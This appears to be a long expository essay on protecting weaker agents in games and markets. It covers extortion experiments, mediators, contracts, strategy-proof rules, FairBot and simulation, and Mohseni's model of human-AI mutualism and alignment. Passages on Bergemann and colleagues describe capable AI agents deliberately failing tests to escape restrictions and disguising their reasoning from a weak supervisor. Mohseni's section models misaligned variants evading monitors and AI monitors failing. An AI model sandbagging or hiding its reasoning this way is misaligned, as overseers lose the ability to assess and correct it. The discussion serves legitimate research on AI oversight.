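People often refuse unfair terms even when refusing costs them money. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) had 60 students play 60 rounds against a computer program, without telling them what they were playing against. Each point was worth 10 cents. Half of the students faced an extortionate program and half a generous one. A student could expect to earn the most against either program by always cooperating.

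The students cooperated in 34.2% of rounds against the extortioners and in 67.7% against the generous programs. The extortioners earned more than their human partners, but the generous programs earned over 18% more than the extortioners. When a student cooperated ten percentage points less against the harsher extortioner, the student lost about 1.1 cents a round and the program lost 2.9 cents.

An extortioner cannot be identified from a single move, but the students could resist the program without working out its strategy. They cooperated 81.1% of the time after the program had cooperated and 22.0% after it had defected, and this habit was enough to make extortion unprofitable.

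The resistance faded under other conditions. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, 256 students played either 60 or at least 500 rounds, and only half of them knew that their opponent was a computer. Extortionate programs earned more than generous ones only in the long games against informed students, averaging 2.94 points a round compared with 2.26. In those games, students' cooperation with the extortionate programs rose from 56% in the first 100 rounds to 76% in the last 100. Students who played equally long games against extortionate programs without knowing that their opponent was a computer became less cooperative over time.

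An AI agent that maximises its own payoff and knows that its opponent is a fixed program resembles the informed students. It has no resentment to hold it back, and it will probably give in if it has enough rounds to learn. Its developer would have to design it to refuse, as people do on their own.

Refusal also fails when the stronger side can replace whoever refuses. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski (2016) had one student in each group play separate Prisoner's Dilemmas with two others. In some groups a fourth student waited, and every ten rounds the central player could swap one of the two partners for the fourth. Of the 29 central players with this power, 13 became extortioners, compared with 1 of the 17 without it. The extortioners averaged 27.1 cents per game and their partners 16.1 cents. In groups whose central player had the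 same power but did not extort, both sides averaged 22.1 cents.

The few who resisted an extortioner were usually soon replaced. Their refusal did the extortioner little harm, because someone else was ready to cooperate. The least cooperative partners of extortioners earned €4.59 in total, compared with €7.53 for the least cooperative partners of other central players. Many of those replaced later said they regretted their early choices.

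A stronger player may also care more about winning than about its own earnings. Becks and Milinski (2019), in *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, had pairs of students play 49 rounds, and in some pairs offered a €10 bonus for earning at least 10% more than the partner. Players who extorted their partners to win the bonus earned less from the game itself than generous players did in pairs without a bonus. They did not become more cooperative even though their partners kept punishing them. Unbending strategies and probabilistic refusal both rely on the stronger side wanting to raise its own payoff, so they might not work against an AI agent trained to beat its opponents.

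### Dealings that do not fit the model

Friendly rivals tolerate mistakes in what players do, but both players must agree on what happened. Suppose two CAPRI players are cooperating and one wrongly believes that the other has defected. It punishes the other player, who sees the punishment as an unprovoked defection and punishes in return. Under the five rules, both players are defecting within four rounds, and they continue until one of them cooperates by mistake. Commercial partners often disagree about whether a late delivery or a vague answer broke the deal. A weaker agent may also be worse at judging such cases, which would make the defence less reliable for the agents that most need it.

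The guarantees also apply only to long-run averages between players with the same moves and payoffs. A partner that defects once and never returns gets a payoff of 5, while CAPRI gets 0. If a strong agent can keep coming back under new names, it can repeat this indefinitely. When a buyer and a seller negotiate price, quality and delivery, neither has a single move that counts as defection, and equal numbers of broken promises may not cause equal losses. Someone would have to adapt the five rules to the deal, and the proof would not automatically carry over.

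Strong players may also act together. In the public-goods game this doesn't help them earn more than a friendly rival, whose guarantee covers every combination of the others' strategies, but in other games it can. Ben-Porath distinguishes the payoff a player can guarantee itself from the payoff to which opponents acting independently could limit it, and the two may differ when there are more than two players. Suppose an agent chooses left or right and loses 1 whenever two opponents both pick the same side as it. If the opponents toss separate coins to choose, the agent loses in a quarter of the rounds, and they can't reliably do better while they choose independently. If they secretly share one coin toss, the agent loses in half the rounds whatever strategy it uses.

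## The case for protecting weaker agents through the rules

A friendly-rival strategy protects the agent using it only when the game is long and the players agree about what happened. A marketplace, court or software platform can instead change the rules so that cooperating is in each agent's interest, even in a single round between strangers. A weak agent then needs very little skill, because the safe move is obvious.

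### Handing the decision to a mediator

A mediator is a third party that follows publicly known rules and moves for any player who delegates to it. Suppose two agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma once, and each may choose its own move or delegate it to the mediator. If both delegate, the mediator cooperates for both. If only one delegates, the mediator defects for that one. The table shows what an agent earns.

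| Agent's choice | Partner delegates | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Cooperate | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 1 | 5 | 1 |

Delegating earns 2 more than defecting if the partner also delegates, and the same otherwise. It always earns more than cooperating directly. An agent that delegates never gets less than 1 or less than its partner. Unlike CAPRI, the mediator gives this protection in a single round, to an agent that has no memory and doesn't know what its partner will do.

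The details of the mediator's rules matter more when there are three or more players. Suppose three players each have a token worth 1, and the game doubles every token put in a pot and divides the pot equally among all three. If everyone contributes, each gets 2. If one player stays out and the mediator still contributes for the other two, because this raises their combined payoff, those two get 1.33 each. The outsider keeps its token and ends with 2.33, so it gains by staying out. Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023), in *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, found this problem when they trained a mediator alongside the agents it served. When the mediator was trained only to maximize total payoff, some agents refused to delegate, sometimes to exploit those that did. They fixed this by adding training constraints that made delegating worthwhile for each agent.

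A mediator could also refuse to contribute unless all three players delegate, which would leave a lone outsider with a payoff of 1. But a single holdout would then end cooperation for everyone. *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (2021) points out that when many agents are still learning, they are unlikely to all delegate at the same time. A mediator that punishes outsiders may also hurt the agents that did delegate, since it uses their moves to punish. The paper instead proposes a mediator that only tries to improve the payoffs of those who delegate.

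The benefits of a mediator are also less certain when the players are unequal. Ivanov and colleagues cite a proof that in symmetric games, where all players have the same moves and payoffs, some mediator can always achieve the highest total payoff with everyone willing to delegate to it. They rely on experiments for asymmetric games.

### Contracts with enforced payments

A contract is an agreed and enforced payment between agents that depends on what each one does. Suppose two agents agree that if only one of them defects, it pays the other 3. The first number in each cell is the agent's payoff.

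| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3, 3 | 3, 2 |
| Agent defects | 2, 3 | 1, 1 |

An agent that cooperates now gets 3 whatever its partner does, and one that defects gets 2 or 1. Any payment above 2 would make cooperating an agent's best move whether its partner cooperates or defects. Both agents have a reason to sign the contract, since without it they would expect 1 each.

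*Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) studies contracts of this kind in games with many rounds and changing circumstances. One agent proposes a contract, and any other agent can veto it. In one game, cars approach a lane merge with an ambulance behind them. The penalty for each moment of delay is 100 for the ambulance and 1 for a car. The cars have no reason of their own to let the ambulance through, but a contract lets it pay them to do so.

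Payments can thus produce deals that a mediator could not. In the study by Hauser and colleagues, for example, the richer but less productive player would not contribute everything for a payoff of 72.5 when it could keep 75. But the deal would raise the poorer player's payoff from 25 to 72.5, so the poorer player could pay the richer one 10. Both would then gain, with the richer player ending at 82.5 and the poorer at 62.5.

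All this assumes that somebody enforces the contract. Christoffersen and colleagues change the agents' rewards directly, so breaking a contract is impossible in their model. In general, the enforcer has to see what every agent did, unless it can tell from the result alone who broke the contract. If a buyer and a seller disagree about whether the goods were faulty, a contract protects the weaker party only if that party can get someone to establish the facts.

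### What the mechanisms can guarantee

Tewolde and colleagues proved a theorem that covers mediators, contracts, repetition and reputation. It applies to any game in which the players move once, at the same time. If some combination of actions would give every player more than a Nash equilibrium of that game, such as mutual defection, then each of the four mechanisms has an equilibrium with those higher payoffs. For repetition and reputation, the probability that play continues must also be high enough. The equilibria are subgame perfect, so the threats behind them are credible.

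All the proofs use the same threat, which is to return to the original equilibrium if anyone fails to do its part.

| Mechanism | The better outcome continues as long as | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Everyone has done its part in every earlier round | The same partners and a likely next round |
| Reputation | Everyone in the match is in good standing | A likely next round and full records |
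| Mediation | Everyone delegates | A trusted party that can act for the players |
| Contracts | Everyone signs | Payoffs that players can transfer, and enforcement |

With reputation, players change partners every round and can look up how each new partner has behaved. Suppose the record shows that Ann defected against Bob. She may have cheated him, or she may have been punishing him for cheating Carol. To find out, a new partner has to know whether Bob was in good standing, which depends on whether Carol was in good standing when he defected against her, and so on. The theorem therefore requires records that include partners' partners and go back to the first round. When players can see only their partner's own actions, Tewolde and colleagues prove a weaker result, in which players may have no reason to carry out their threats. A weak agent that struggles with long records might punish the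 wrong partners, and others might then punish it.

The theorem shows that good equilibria exist, but bad ones exist too. If every agent expects the others to defect and to reject any contract, none gains by acting differently. Skill does not solve the problem of choosing between equilibria. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* gives the hypothetical example of two countries that leave a dispute to brilliant strategists, who may still end up at war because they fail to settle on the same equilibrium. A platform could help by making the mediator or the contract the default, so that agents would have to opt out of cooperation instead of arranging it.

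Somebody also has to write the mediator's rules or the contract. Tewolde and colleagues call finding a good mediator or contract the critical task, and they let the agents propose options and vote on them. Agents can then end up competing on their skill at drafting the rules instead of their skill at playing the game.

### Secure cooperation on unfair terms

The theorem covers every outcome that is better for all the players than the original equilibrium, including very unequal ones. Suppose the stronger agent proposes a contract under which a lone defector pays the other agent 4, and the weaker agent pays the stronger one 1.5 if both cooperate. The weaker agent's payoff comes first in each cell.

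| | Stronger cooperates | Stronger defects |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker cooperates | 1.5, 4.5 | 4, 1 |
| Weaker defects | 1, 4 | 1, 1 |

Cooperating is still each agent's best move, whatever the other does. The weaker agent accepts the contract because 1.5 is more than the 1 it would get without one, but it receives only an eighth of the joint gain. An extortioner that insisted on the same division would average only 4.04 and leave its partner with 1.43. The contract avoids the losses that extortion causes, and the stronger agent receives most of the benefit.

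The unfair payment is stable only because the fine is larger. With a fine of 3, the weaker agent could defect against a cooperating partner and keep 2, which is more than the 1.5 it gets by cooperating. To prevent this in general, the fine must be greater than 2 plus the payment. Better enforcement therefore makes cooperation safer, but it also lets a stronger agent demand more.

Christoffersen and colleagues proved that this outcome is to be expected when a single agent proposes the contract. If that agent can choose from a rich enough range of contracts, every subgame-perfect equilibrium produces the highest possible total payoff, but the proposer takes the entire gain and the others get exactly what they would have had without a contract. Letting several agents propose does not reliably solve the problem, because some equilibria may then fall short of the highest total. Christoffersen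 and colleagues suggest limiting the size of payments, though this might reduce the total payoff. A ban on payments would have stopped the stronger agent from taking 1.5, but it would also have prevented the poorer player from paying the richer one to contribute.

#### Promises that need no consent

The proposed contract at least required the weaker agent's signature. Jackson and Wilkie (2005), in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, considered players who can each make binding promises of payment without the other's agreement. With the standard payoffs, an agent can do better than by trading rewards for mutual cooperation. It can promise its partner slightly more than 1 for cooperating and then defect. The partner cooperates because defecting would earn it only 1, and the agent keeps almost 4.

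Jackson and Wilkie call this amount an agent's "solo payoff", the most it could secure if it alone could make promises. They proved that when two players can both make promises, an outcome is stable only if each gets at least its solo payoff. Here the solo payoffs total 8 and mutual cooperation produces only 6, so it is not stable. This result depends on the exact numbers. If defecting against a cooperator yielded 4 instead of 5, the solo payoffs would be 3 each, and mutual cooperation could be stable.

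In practice, perhaps only a large company's agent can make promises that others believe. It could then earn almost 4, while the weaker agent would get just over 1. Their combined payoff would be 1 lower than under mutual cooperation.

A third player can restore cooperation, even if it makes no moves. Suppose a player promises to pay each of two others a large sum if it defects. In a two-player game, the other player could cancel such a promise by offering to pay the money back. With three players, whoever wants to cancel it has to pay back both sums but receives only one. Jackson and Wilkie showed that the extra player can work like an escrow agent, which holds a deposit and returns it if the depositor behaves as agreed.

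Payments promised in a single step can even leave the recipient with a net loss. Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments*, describe a game in which two players each choose A or B. If both choose A, each gets 0. If both choose B, the first gets 10 and the second −3. If they choose differently, each gets −2. The first player wants both to choose B, so it has to pay the second. But if the first player is going to choose B, the second would get only −2 by choosing A, so a payment of 1 is enough to keep it at B. The second player ends with −2, whereas it would have had 0 without payments.

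Geffner and colleagues' remedy is to make promises in small steps. In each stage, a player can add at most 1 to what it has promised, and the talks continue only if both agree. The first player adds 1 in each of six stages, so that both choosing B is eventually worth 4 to it and 3 to the other. If either deviates, the talks end, both choose A and each gets 0. No single step is large enough for either player to destroy this fallback. The researchers proved that, apart from a few unusual cases, such a process can reach any division of the highest total that leaves every player better off than before.

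The process can support many divisions of the gain, so the players still have to choose one. Geffner and colleagues suggest a default, such as an equal split, for when the players reach no explicit agreement. Such a default protects a weaker agent's share, which veto rights and enforcement alone do not.

### Rules that give strategy nothing to win

Some rules make clever tactics useless, which limits what a skilful agent can gain. A rule is strategy-proof if stating one's true preferences is always a best choice. In *Leveling the Playing Field*, Pathak and Sönmez (2008) studied what happens without this property, using Boston's former system for assigning children to state schools. Families ranked the schools. Each school first admitted children whose families had ranked it first, in order of priority, and these places were final. It considered second choices only if it had places left.

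Suppose three schools, North, South and East, have one place each, and three children all prefer them in that order. Ana has the highest priority at North, Ben has the highest at South, and Cara has the lowest at both. If everyone ranks the schools honestly, Ana gets North, Ben gets South and Cara gets East. But if Cara's parents rank South first, she takes its only place in the first round. South is full by the time it considers Ben, so he goes to East despite his higher priority at South. His parents could have prevented this by ranking South first, but only if they understood the system.

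Pathak and Sönmez proved that honest families in effect lose their priority to strategic ones at every school they do not rank first. Strategic families also have a reason to oppose reform, because they do at least as well in the best equilibrium of this system as under a strategy-proof alternative. In 2005 Boston replaced the system with deferred acceptance, under which places stay provisional until the end. South would hold a place for Cara, then give it to Ben when North rejected him, and neither child could gain from a dishonest ranking.

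Deferred acceptance removes the reward for strategy but not the advantage of having a high priority. No rule for haggling over a price works as well. If a platform fixes the price of a television at $75 before it knows what either side would accept, buyer and seller need only answer yes or no, and neither can gain by lying. But a seller who wants at least $80 will refuse, even if the buyer would have paid $100. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that when neither side can be sure a sale is worthwhile, any rule that needs no outside money and keeps both sides honest and willing to take part will miss some worthwhile sales.

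#### Making the safe choice easy to recognise

A strategy-proof rule helps a weak agent only if the agent tells the truth, and the agent may not see why truth-telling is in its interest. In a sealed-bid auction where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, it is best to bid exactly what the item is worth to you, but many people bid more or less. Li (2017), in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, used a stricter standard to explain why people make this mistake. A strategy is obviously dominant if, whenever an agent could first depart from it, the best possible result of departing is no better than the worst possible result of staying with it.

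The sealed-bid auction fails this test. If the item is worth 10 to a bidder, a bid of 12 might win it at a price of 3, whereas an honest bid might lose the auction. To see that honesty is still better, the bidder has to compare the two bids against each possible set of rival bids. An ascending auction, in which the price rises until only one bidder remains, passes the test. At a price of 6, a bidder who leaves earns nothing, while one who stays until the price reaches 10 can't lose money. In Li's experiments, people made the best choice more often under rules that passed the test. Likewise, a rule that needs no case-by-case reasoning is safer for an AI agent of limited ability than one that requires the agent to trust or reproduce a proof.

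#### Removing the advantage of speed

An agent can also profit just by being faster. Most stock exchanges process orders one at a time, in the order they arrive. When news changes the value of a share, traders whose existing offers are out of date try to cancel them, while others race to accept them first. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) studies one such race, involving two securities that follow the same index of American shares. One trades in Chicago and the other in New York, and their prices briefly differ whenever one moves first. The paper estimates that these gaps were worth about $75 million a year. Between 2005 and 2011, the median gap shrank from 97 thousandths of a second to 7. Faster trading changed who made the profit, but the profit from each gap stayed about the same.

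"The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race" (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) proposes that exchanges collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then match them all at a single price. A trader that is a thousandth of a second faster than others would have an advantage only if news that affects prices arrives in the last thousandth of a second of the interval, which is 1% of the time. When several traders see the news before the interval ends, they have to compete by offering better prices.

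Slower traders lose only a little to faster ones on each trade, but these losses add up to a large sum. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, used London Stock Exchange records that included failed attempts to trade. Races to trade first made up about a fifth of trading volume in the shares they studied, and six firms accounted for more than 80% of wins and losses. The researchers estimated that about $5 billion a year was at stake in these races in stock markets worldwide, and found that eliminating them would reduce investors' cost of trading by 17%.

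Markets for AI agents could use the same rule, since a cheap agent may respond more slowly than an expensive one. Batching would not help an agent that misjudges an item's value, however long it has to think.

### Reading each other's code

Software agents could also build trust in a way that people can't, by showing each other their code. In the simplest version, an agent cooperates only if its partner's code is identical to its own, so even one harmless difference would prevent cooperation. If two agents instead tried to predict each other by running each other's code, they might never finish, because each run would include a run of the other.

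*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes FairBot, a program that reads its opponent's code and looks for a proof that the opponent will cooperate with it. If it finds one, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic under which a formal system that can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" can also prove the statement itself. Here, the statement is that both FairBots cooperate. If it were provable, each would find the proof and cooperate, so it would be true. The system can prove this conditional, so it can also prove that both cooperate, and each FairBot finds that proof.

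FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, as long as its proof system is sound. In a single round, it therefore gets a payoff of at least 1 and never less than its opponent's, however capable the opponent is. A weaker agent could use FairBot even if it couldn't have designed it.

An agent that shows its code can also be exploited. Barasz and colleagues designed another program, PrudentBot, which cooperates with FairBot and with itself but defects against a program that always cooperates. The unconditional cooperator gets 0 because its code reveals that it will not retaliate.

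The approach is difficult to apply to current AI agents because nobody can prove from a large language model's billions of parameters how it will behave in a negotiation. A strong agent that wanted a FairBot's cooperation would have to act through a program simple enough for the FairBot to analyze.

#### When only one side can look

Often only one agent can see how the other works. A company that sells access to a private model can download a small open model and run it thousands of times to learn how it negotiates. The small model's owner can't do the same to the private model. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) analysed games in which one player can give up some payoff to simulate the other and learn its move in advance.

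"Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players" proves that letting one player simulate the other helps both if the only obstacle to cooperation is that the simulated player can't be trusted. Suppose one agent can either walk away, leaving both with 1, or trust its partner. A trusted partner can cooperate, which gives each of them 3, or cheat, which gives it 5 and the agent 0. Without simulation the partner would cheat, so the agent walks away. Now suppose the agent can give up 0.1 to find out what its partner will do before deciding. In equilibrium, the agent checks half the time and otherwise trusts blindly, while the partner cheats 10% of the time. (If the partner never cheated, the agent would stop checking.) The agent averages 2.7 and the partner 3. A weak agent that can inspect a strong one like this is much better protected.

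Simulation does not help in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, because the simulating player still earns more by defecting, whatever it learns. In Matching Pennies, simulation lets that player win every round.

Kovařík and colleagues also proved that simulation can make both players worse off. Suppose two agents can enter a joint venture that pays each 2, but they must also play Matching Pennies for a stake of 3. Without simulation, each expects 2. If one can easily simulate the other after they enter, the other would lose the stake and end with −1, so it stays out and both get nothing. A strong agent might do better if it could prove that it will not simulate the other.

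A weak agent that refuses unfair offers can benefit from being easy to simulate, as a CAPRI player gains by announcing its strategy. Being easy to simulate is dangerous mainly for an agent that accepts whatever it can get.

### Rules for agents that can hide their strength

Identifying weak agents in order to give them special protection is hard, partly because a capable agent can pretend to be weak. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, published in September, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) study a designer who knows neither what an AI agent wants nor what it can do. In their model, a capable agent can deliberately fail a test, but a less capable one can't pass a test that is beyond it.

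In one example, the designer tests an agent and then decides which actions to permit. The agent has a bias, meaning it prefers actions some distance from those the designer would choose. If more capable agents are less biased, the designer can give more freedom to agents that show more ability, and do as well as if it knew each agent's ability and bias from the start. Capable agents want that freedom, so they have a reason to show their ability, and less capable agents can't imitate them.

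If more capable agents are more biased, the designer would like to restrict them more tightly. Those agents would then pretend to be less capable in order to avoid the restrictions. Bergemann and colleagues show that the designer can do no better than allowing every agent the same actions, so testing is useless.

If a marketplace offered better terms to agents that scored poorly on a bargaining test, a strong agent could fail the test on purpose to get those terms. Mediators, strategy-proof rules and batch auctions avoid this problem because they treat all agents alike, without anyone having to identify the weak ones.

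Bergemann and colleagues also consider using a weak agent to supervise a strong one. The weak agent does not know the right action, but it can observe the strong agent's bias, for example by reading its reasoning. The designer gives the weak agent a list of reward schedules and lets it choose one for the strong agent. Bergemann and colleagues show how to write the list so that the weak agent's own best choice leads the strong agent to act as the designer wants, even if the weak agent is biased too. The result holds only if the weak agent reads the strong agent's bias correctly, which is harder if the strong agent can disguise its reasoning.

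## The case that only leverage or goodwill protects the weaker side

A friendly rival deters its partner by withholding cooperation, and an enforced contract deters by taking money from whoever breaks it. Both work only if the stronger agent has something to lose. An older, more pessimistic view therefore holds that a weaker party is safe only while it can harm the stronger side or withhold something that side needs. Without such leverage, it depends on the stronger side's goodwill.

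David Hume gave the classic statement of this view in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). He imagined rational creatures living among people but so weak that they could never "make us feel the effects of their resentment". Hume thought that humanity would oblige us to treat these creatures gently, but that justice would not apply to them and they could own nothing against our will. Zagorac calls the passage controversial in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*. Baier explains in *Hume on Resentment* that Hume believed a true society requires rough equality. The creatures can obey, give up their possessions and resent their position, but they neither take part in nor benefit from the conventions that create rights.

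The philosopher David Gauthier built a moral theory on a similar idea in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He argued that moral rules are the constraints that self-interested people would rationally accept because each gains from them. Under his theory, the parties may not bargain from advantages won by coercion, and nobody may improve their position by making another person worse off than if the two had never met. But he accepted that a self-interested party has a reason to respect this limit only when it gains from cooperating. A party that would gain more by coercing someone much weaker has no reason under his theory to refrain.

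### Mohseni's argument

Unlike Hume and Gauthier, who asked what the strong owe the weak, Mohseni asks what the weak can expect to get. He writes about "mutualism" between humans and AI, a term from biology for a relationship that leaves both partners better off than they would be without each other. His argument has four premises, and he supports some better than others.

| Premise | Status |
|---|---|
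| Mutualism lasts only while humans are better off than they were before AI | True by definition |
| Humans are better off only if they have enough leverage or the AI is aligned enough with them | Proved in the model |
| Humans lose that leverage as AI becomes more capable | Assumed |
| AI stays aligned enough only while misaligned variants reliably face sanctions | Proved, if variants that keep more resources spread faster |

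If all four are true, mutual need can't replace alignment as AI becomes more capable, and alignment itself will not last without sanctions.

The first premise compares the outcome with a world without AI. A threat can leave a party worse off than in that world even after a peaceful deal, as happened to the agent that accepted 0 to avoid −5. In Mohseni's model, humans lose some fraction of their earlier welfare if bargaining fails. This loss need not involve violence, since an AI could outbid them for land and energy.

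### When exchange is enough

In the model, humans and the AI divide one unit of resources, and humans get a share x. Human welfare is 1 − e^(−sx), where s is how productive resources are in human hands. Before AI, humans have all the resources and s is 1, so their welfare is 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63. AI then raises s. If s is 4, humans need a quarter of the resources to match their earlier welfare, because 4x must equal 1.

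The AI produces κ(1 − x), where κ is its capability, as long as humans get enough to sustain their labour, institutions and infrastructure. If they get less, it produces only θκ(1 − x), where θ is the AI's independence, which is 0 if it can produce nothing without humans and 1 if it does not need them.

Suppose the AI cares only about its own output. With all the resources and no human help, it would produce κθ. It therefore gains from a deal only if

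κ(1 − x) > κθ, which means x < 1 − θ.

Humans gain only if x is more than 1/4. If sustaining human labour takes less than a quarter of the resources, a deal can benefit both sides only when 1 − θ is more than 1/4, so independence (θ) must be below 0.75. The table assumes that sustaining human labour takes 5% of the resources.

| AI's independence (θ) | Largest share it would give up | Human welfare at that share (0.63 before AI) |
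|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 75% | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.86 |
| 0.75 | 25% | 0.63 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 0.33 |
| 1 | None | 0 |

Capability cancels out of the condition, because it multiplies the AI's output by the same factor with and without human help. An AI that becomes a thousand times more capable but depends on humans as much as before would still give up the same share of its output without human help. Mohseni therefore has to assume separately that independence rises with capability. That would happen if AI could do all the work humans do and robots could run the supply chain for computing, but it might not if new tasks for humans kept appearing.

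The same reasoning applies to two AI agents. If a platform's agent could produce 90% as much without a particular supplier, it would never give the supplier more than 10% of what they produce together, however well the supplier's agent bargained.

#### Bargaining power

The condition shows when a mutually beneficial deal exists, but not whether the parties will reach it. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power offers humans only the minimum needed for them to accept the deal and keep working. Suppose humans would lose half their earlier welfare if talks failed. If s is 4, the AI could then secure their cooperation with about 9.5% of the resources, and their welfare would fall from 0.63 to 0.32. This is true even if the AI could produce nothing without them.

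Mohseni solved the model for 16,384 combinations of its parameters. The condition for a mutually beneficial deal held in 62.3% of them, but the parties reached such a deal without goodwill in only 36.8%. These figures depend on the ranges he chose, so they are not probabilities, but they do show that dependence alone protects the weaker side less than it seems to.

Leverage also requires that the stronger side can't get the same thing elsewhere. Mohseni proved that if several identical groups can supply what the AI needs, competition between them leaves each with only its disagreement payoff. The students who resisted an extortioner and lost their place to someone more compliant were in this position. In one of Mohseni's examples, 5% of the population controls what the AI depends on, such as computing. This group needs no goodwill from the AI until independence reaches 0.92, while everyone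 else already needs a great deal at 0.5. The gap arises because he also gives the majority less bargaining power and more to lose from conflict.

#### The ability to do damage

A party that nobody needs may still have leverage if it can do damage. Suppose the AI no longer needs humans, but they could destroy 50 units of its output if talks failed. If its capability is 100, it would give up anything less than half the resources to avoid this loss, and humans need only a quarter. If its capability is 1,000, the same damage is only 5% of its potential output, so it would give up at most 5% of the resources.

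Leverage from withholding help and leverage from threatening damage can add up. An AI with an independence of 0.9 would give up 10% to keep human help. If humans could also destroy a fifth of its potential output, it would give up to 30%. But leverage that comes only from threats does not count as mutualism, because the AI would do better without humans. Mohseni assumes that the damage humans can do will not grow as fast as AI capability. This is plausible but far from certain, since a more productive system may also have more for others to damage.

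### How much goodwill it takes

Once an AI neither needs nor fears humans, it will leave them resources only if it cares about their welfare. Mohseni represents this with an alignment parameter α, between 0 and 1. The AI maximises

(1 − α) × own output + α × human welfare.

Suppose the AI has nearly all the bargaining power and humans hold the quarter they need. Giving them slightly more costs the AI κ per unit of resources in output, and raises human welfare by 4/e, or about 1.47, per unit. Humans end up better off than before AI only if the AI still wants to give more at this point:

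α × 1.47 > (1 − α) × κ, which means α > κ/(κ + 1.47).

The AI's alignment must therefore be above 0.87 at a capability of 10, 0.986 at 100, and 0.9985 at 1,000. The exact numbers depend on the units for output and welfare, so only the trend towards 1 is meaningful.

That trend depends on what Mohseni calls the premise of insatiable goals, that extra resources become ever more valuable to the AI compared with their value to humans. If AI made resources more productive for humans as fast as for itself, so that s always equalled κ, an alignment of about 0.73 would be enough at any level of capability. In Mohseni's calculations, about 42% of the combinations required an alignment of 0.9 or more when the value of the goals grew with capability, and none did when it stayed fixed. The need for some goodwill is therefore much better supported than the need for nearly perfect goodwill.

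An AI's goodwill might also be directed at the wrong thing, such as a measure of human welfare, like reported satisfaction, that only partly tracks actual welfare. Suppose half the weight in this measure is on something that does not change with human welfare. An AI with a nominal alignment of 0.99 then behaves as if its alignment were 0.98. At a capability of 100, this drop takes it from above the required level of alignment to below it.

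In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a strong agent's goodwill can protect its partner, but it can also let a ruthless partner exploit the agent. Suppose the strong agent plays once with the usual payoffs, giving its partner's payoff a weight of α and its own a weight of 1 − α. Against a cooperator, cooperating is worth 3 to it and defecting is worth 5(1 − α), so it cooperates if α is at least 0.4. If its greater strength let it get 50 by defecting, α would have to be at least 0.94. But with the usual payoffs, an agent whose α is 0.4 also cooperates with a defector, because its partner's 5 is worth 2 to it and mutual defection is worth only 1.

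### Selection against generous agents

Developers copy, modify and retire AI systems, so an AI's goodwill also has to last when systems without it compete to replace it. Mohseni assumes that variants spread in proportion to the resources they keep. Suppose an aligned variant leaves humans a quarter of its resources and a misaligned one leaves them nothing. If monitors take half the resources of every misaligned variant they catch, they have to catch more than half of them to prevent the misaligned variant from spreading, because at a catch rate of exactly half, both variants keep three quarters of their resources on average.

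A sanction here can be any loss, including a developer retiring a model or customers leaving it. Developers may therefore be able to favour generous variants, as breeders favour tame animals. But commercial pressure could favour less generous agents, because a firm that buys a negotiating agent gains when the agent concedes less.

The danger is greater if the monitors are AIs from the same population. Suppose they catch 90% of misaligned variants when all the monitors are aligned, and proportionally fewer as misaligned variants spread. With the same sanction, misaligned variants die out if they start below 44% of the population and take over if they start above it. Mohseni therefore recommends drawing monitors from outside the population they monitor.

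One generous AI can't make up for the others. When several AIs care about humans, each would prefer that another provide for them, and those that give the most grow the slowest. Mohseni proved that if any AI with resources is less aligned than a single AI would need to be, the human share eventually falls to the baseline of one quarter or lower.

### Comparative advantage

In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024), the economics writer Noah Smith offers a reason to think that humans will keep their leverage. He accepts that AI may become better than people at everything, but argues that people could still have well-paid work by doing what they are least bad at, which economists call their comparative advantage.

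In Smith's example, a given amount of computing power produces $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor, while a human doctor produces $200. But the same computing power could produce $2,000 doing electrical engineering. If the AI does the engineering and the human sees the patient, they produce $2,200 together. If the AI sees the patient, they produce $1,000 plus whatever the human can earn elsewhere. Smith argues that cheaper computing does not remove the human's role, because a richer society also finds more valuable uses for computing.

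The argument requires a limit on AI that does not apply equally to humans. Computing power is such a limit, but energy is not, because humans need it too. If making more computing power took only energy, the owners of AI could bid up the price of energy until people could no longer afford food. Horses kept their comparative advantage in pulling things after the car arrived, but their numbers collapsed because people had more profitable uses for the land and labour that horses required. In a 2026 introduction to the essay, Smith describes it as a case for some legal limit on the energy and land that data centres may use. *On comparative advantage and AGI* adds that no economic law guarantees a job for everyone who wants one, or wages above any particular level.

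Mohseni replies that comparative advantage shows only that humans add something, which means independence is below 1. To be better off than before AI, humans must add more than the share of resources they need. In Smith's example, the human raises the total from $2,000 to $2,200, so independence in the model's terms is about 0.91 and the AI would give up at most 9%. That is too little if humans need a quarter of the resources, but enough if AI has made resources 20 times as productive for them, because they then need only 5%. The disagreement therefore depends on whether the share humans need falls faster than the share they contribute, which neither Mohseni nor Smith settles.

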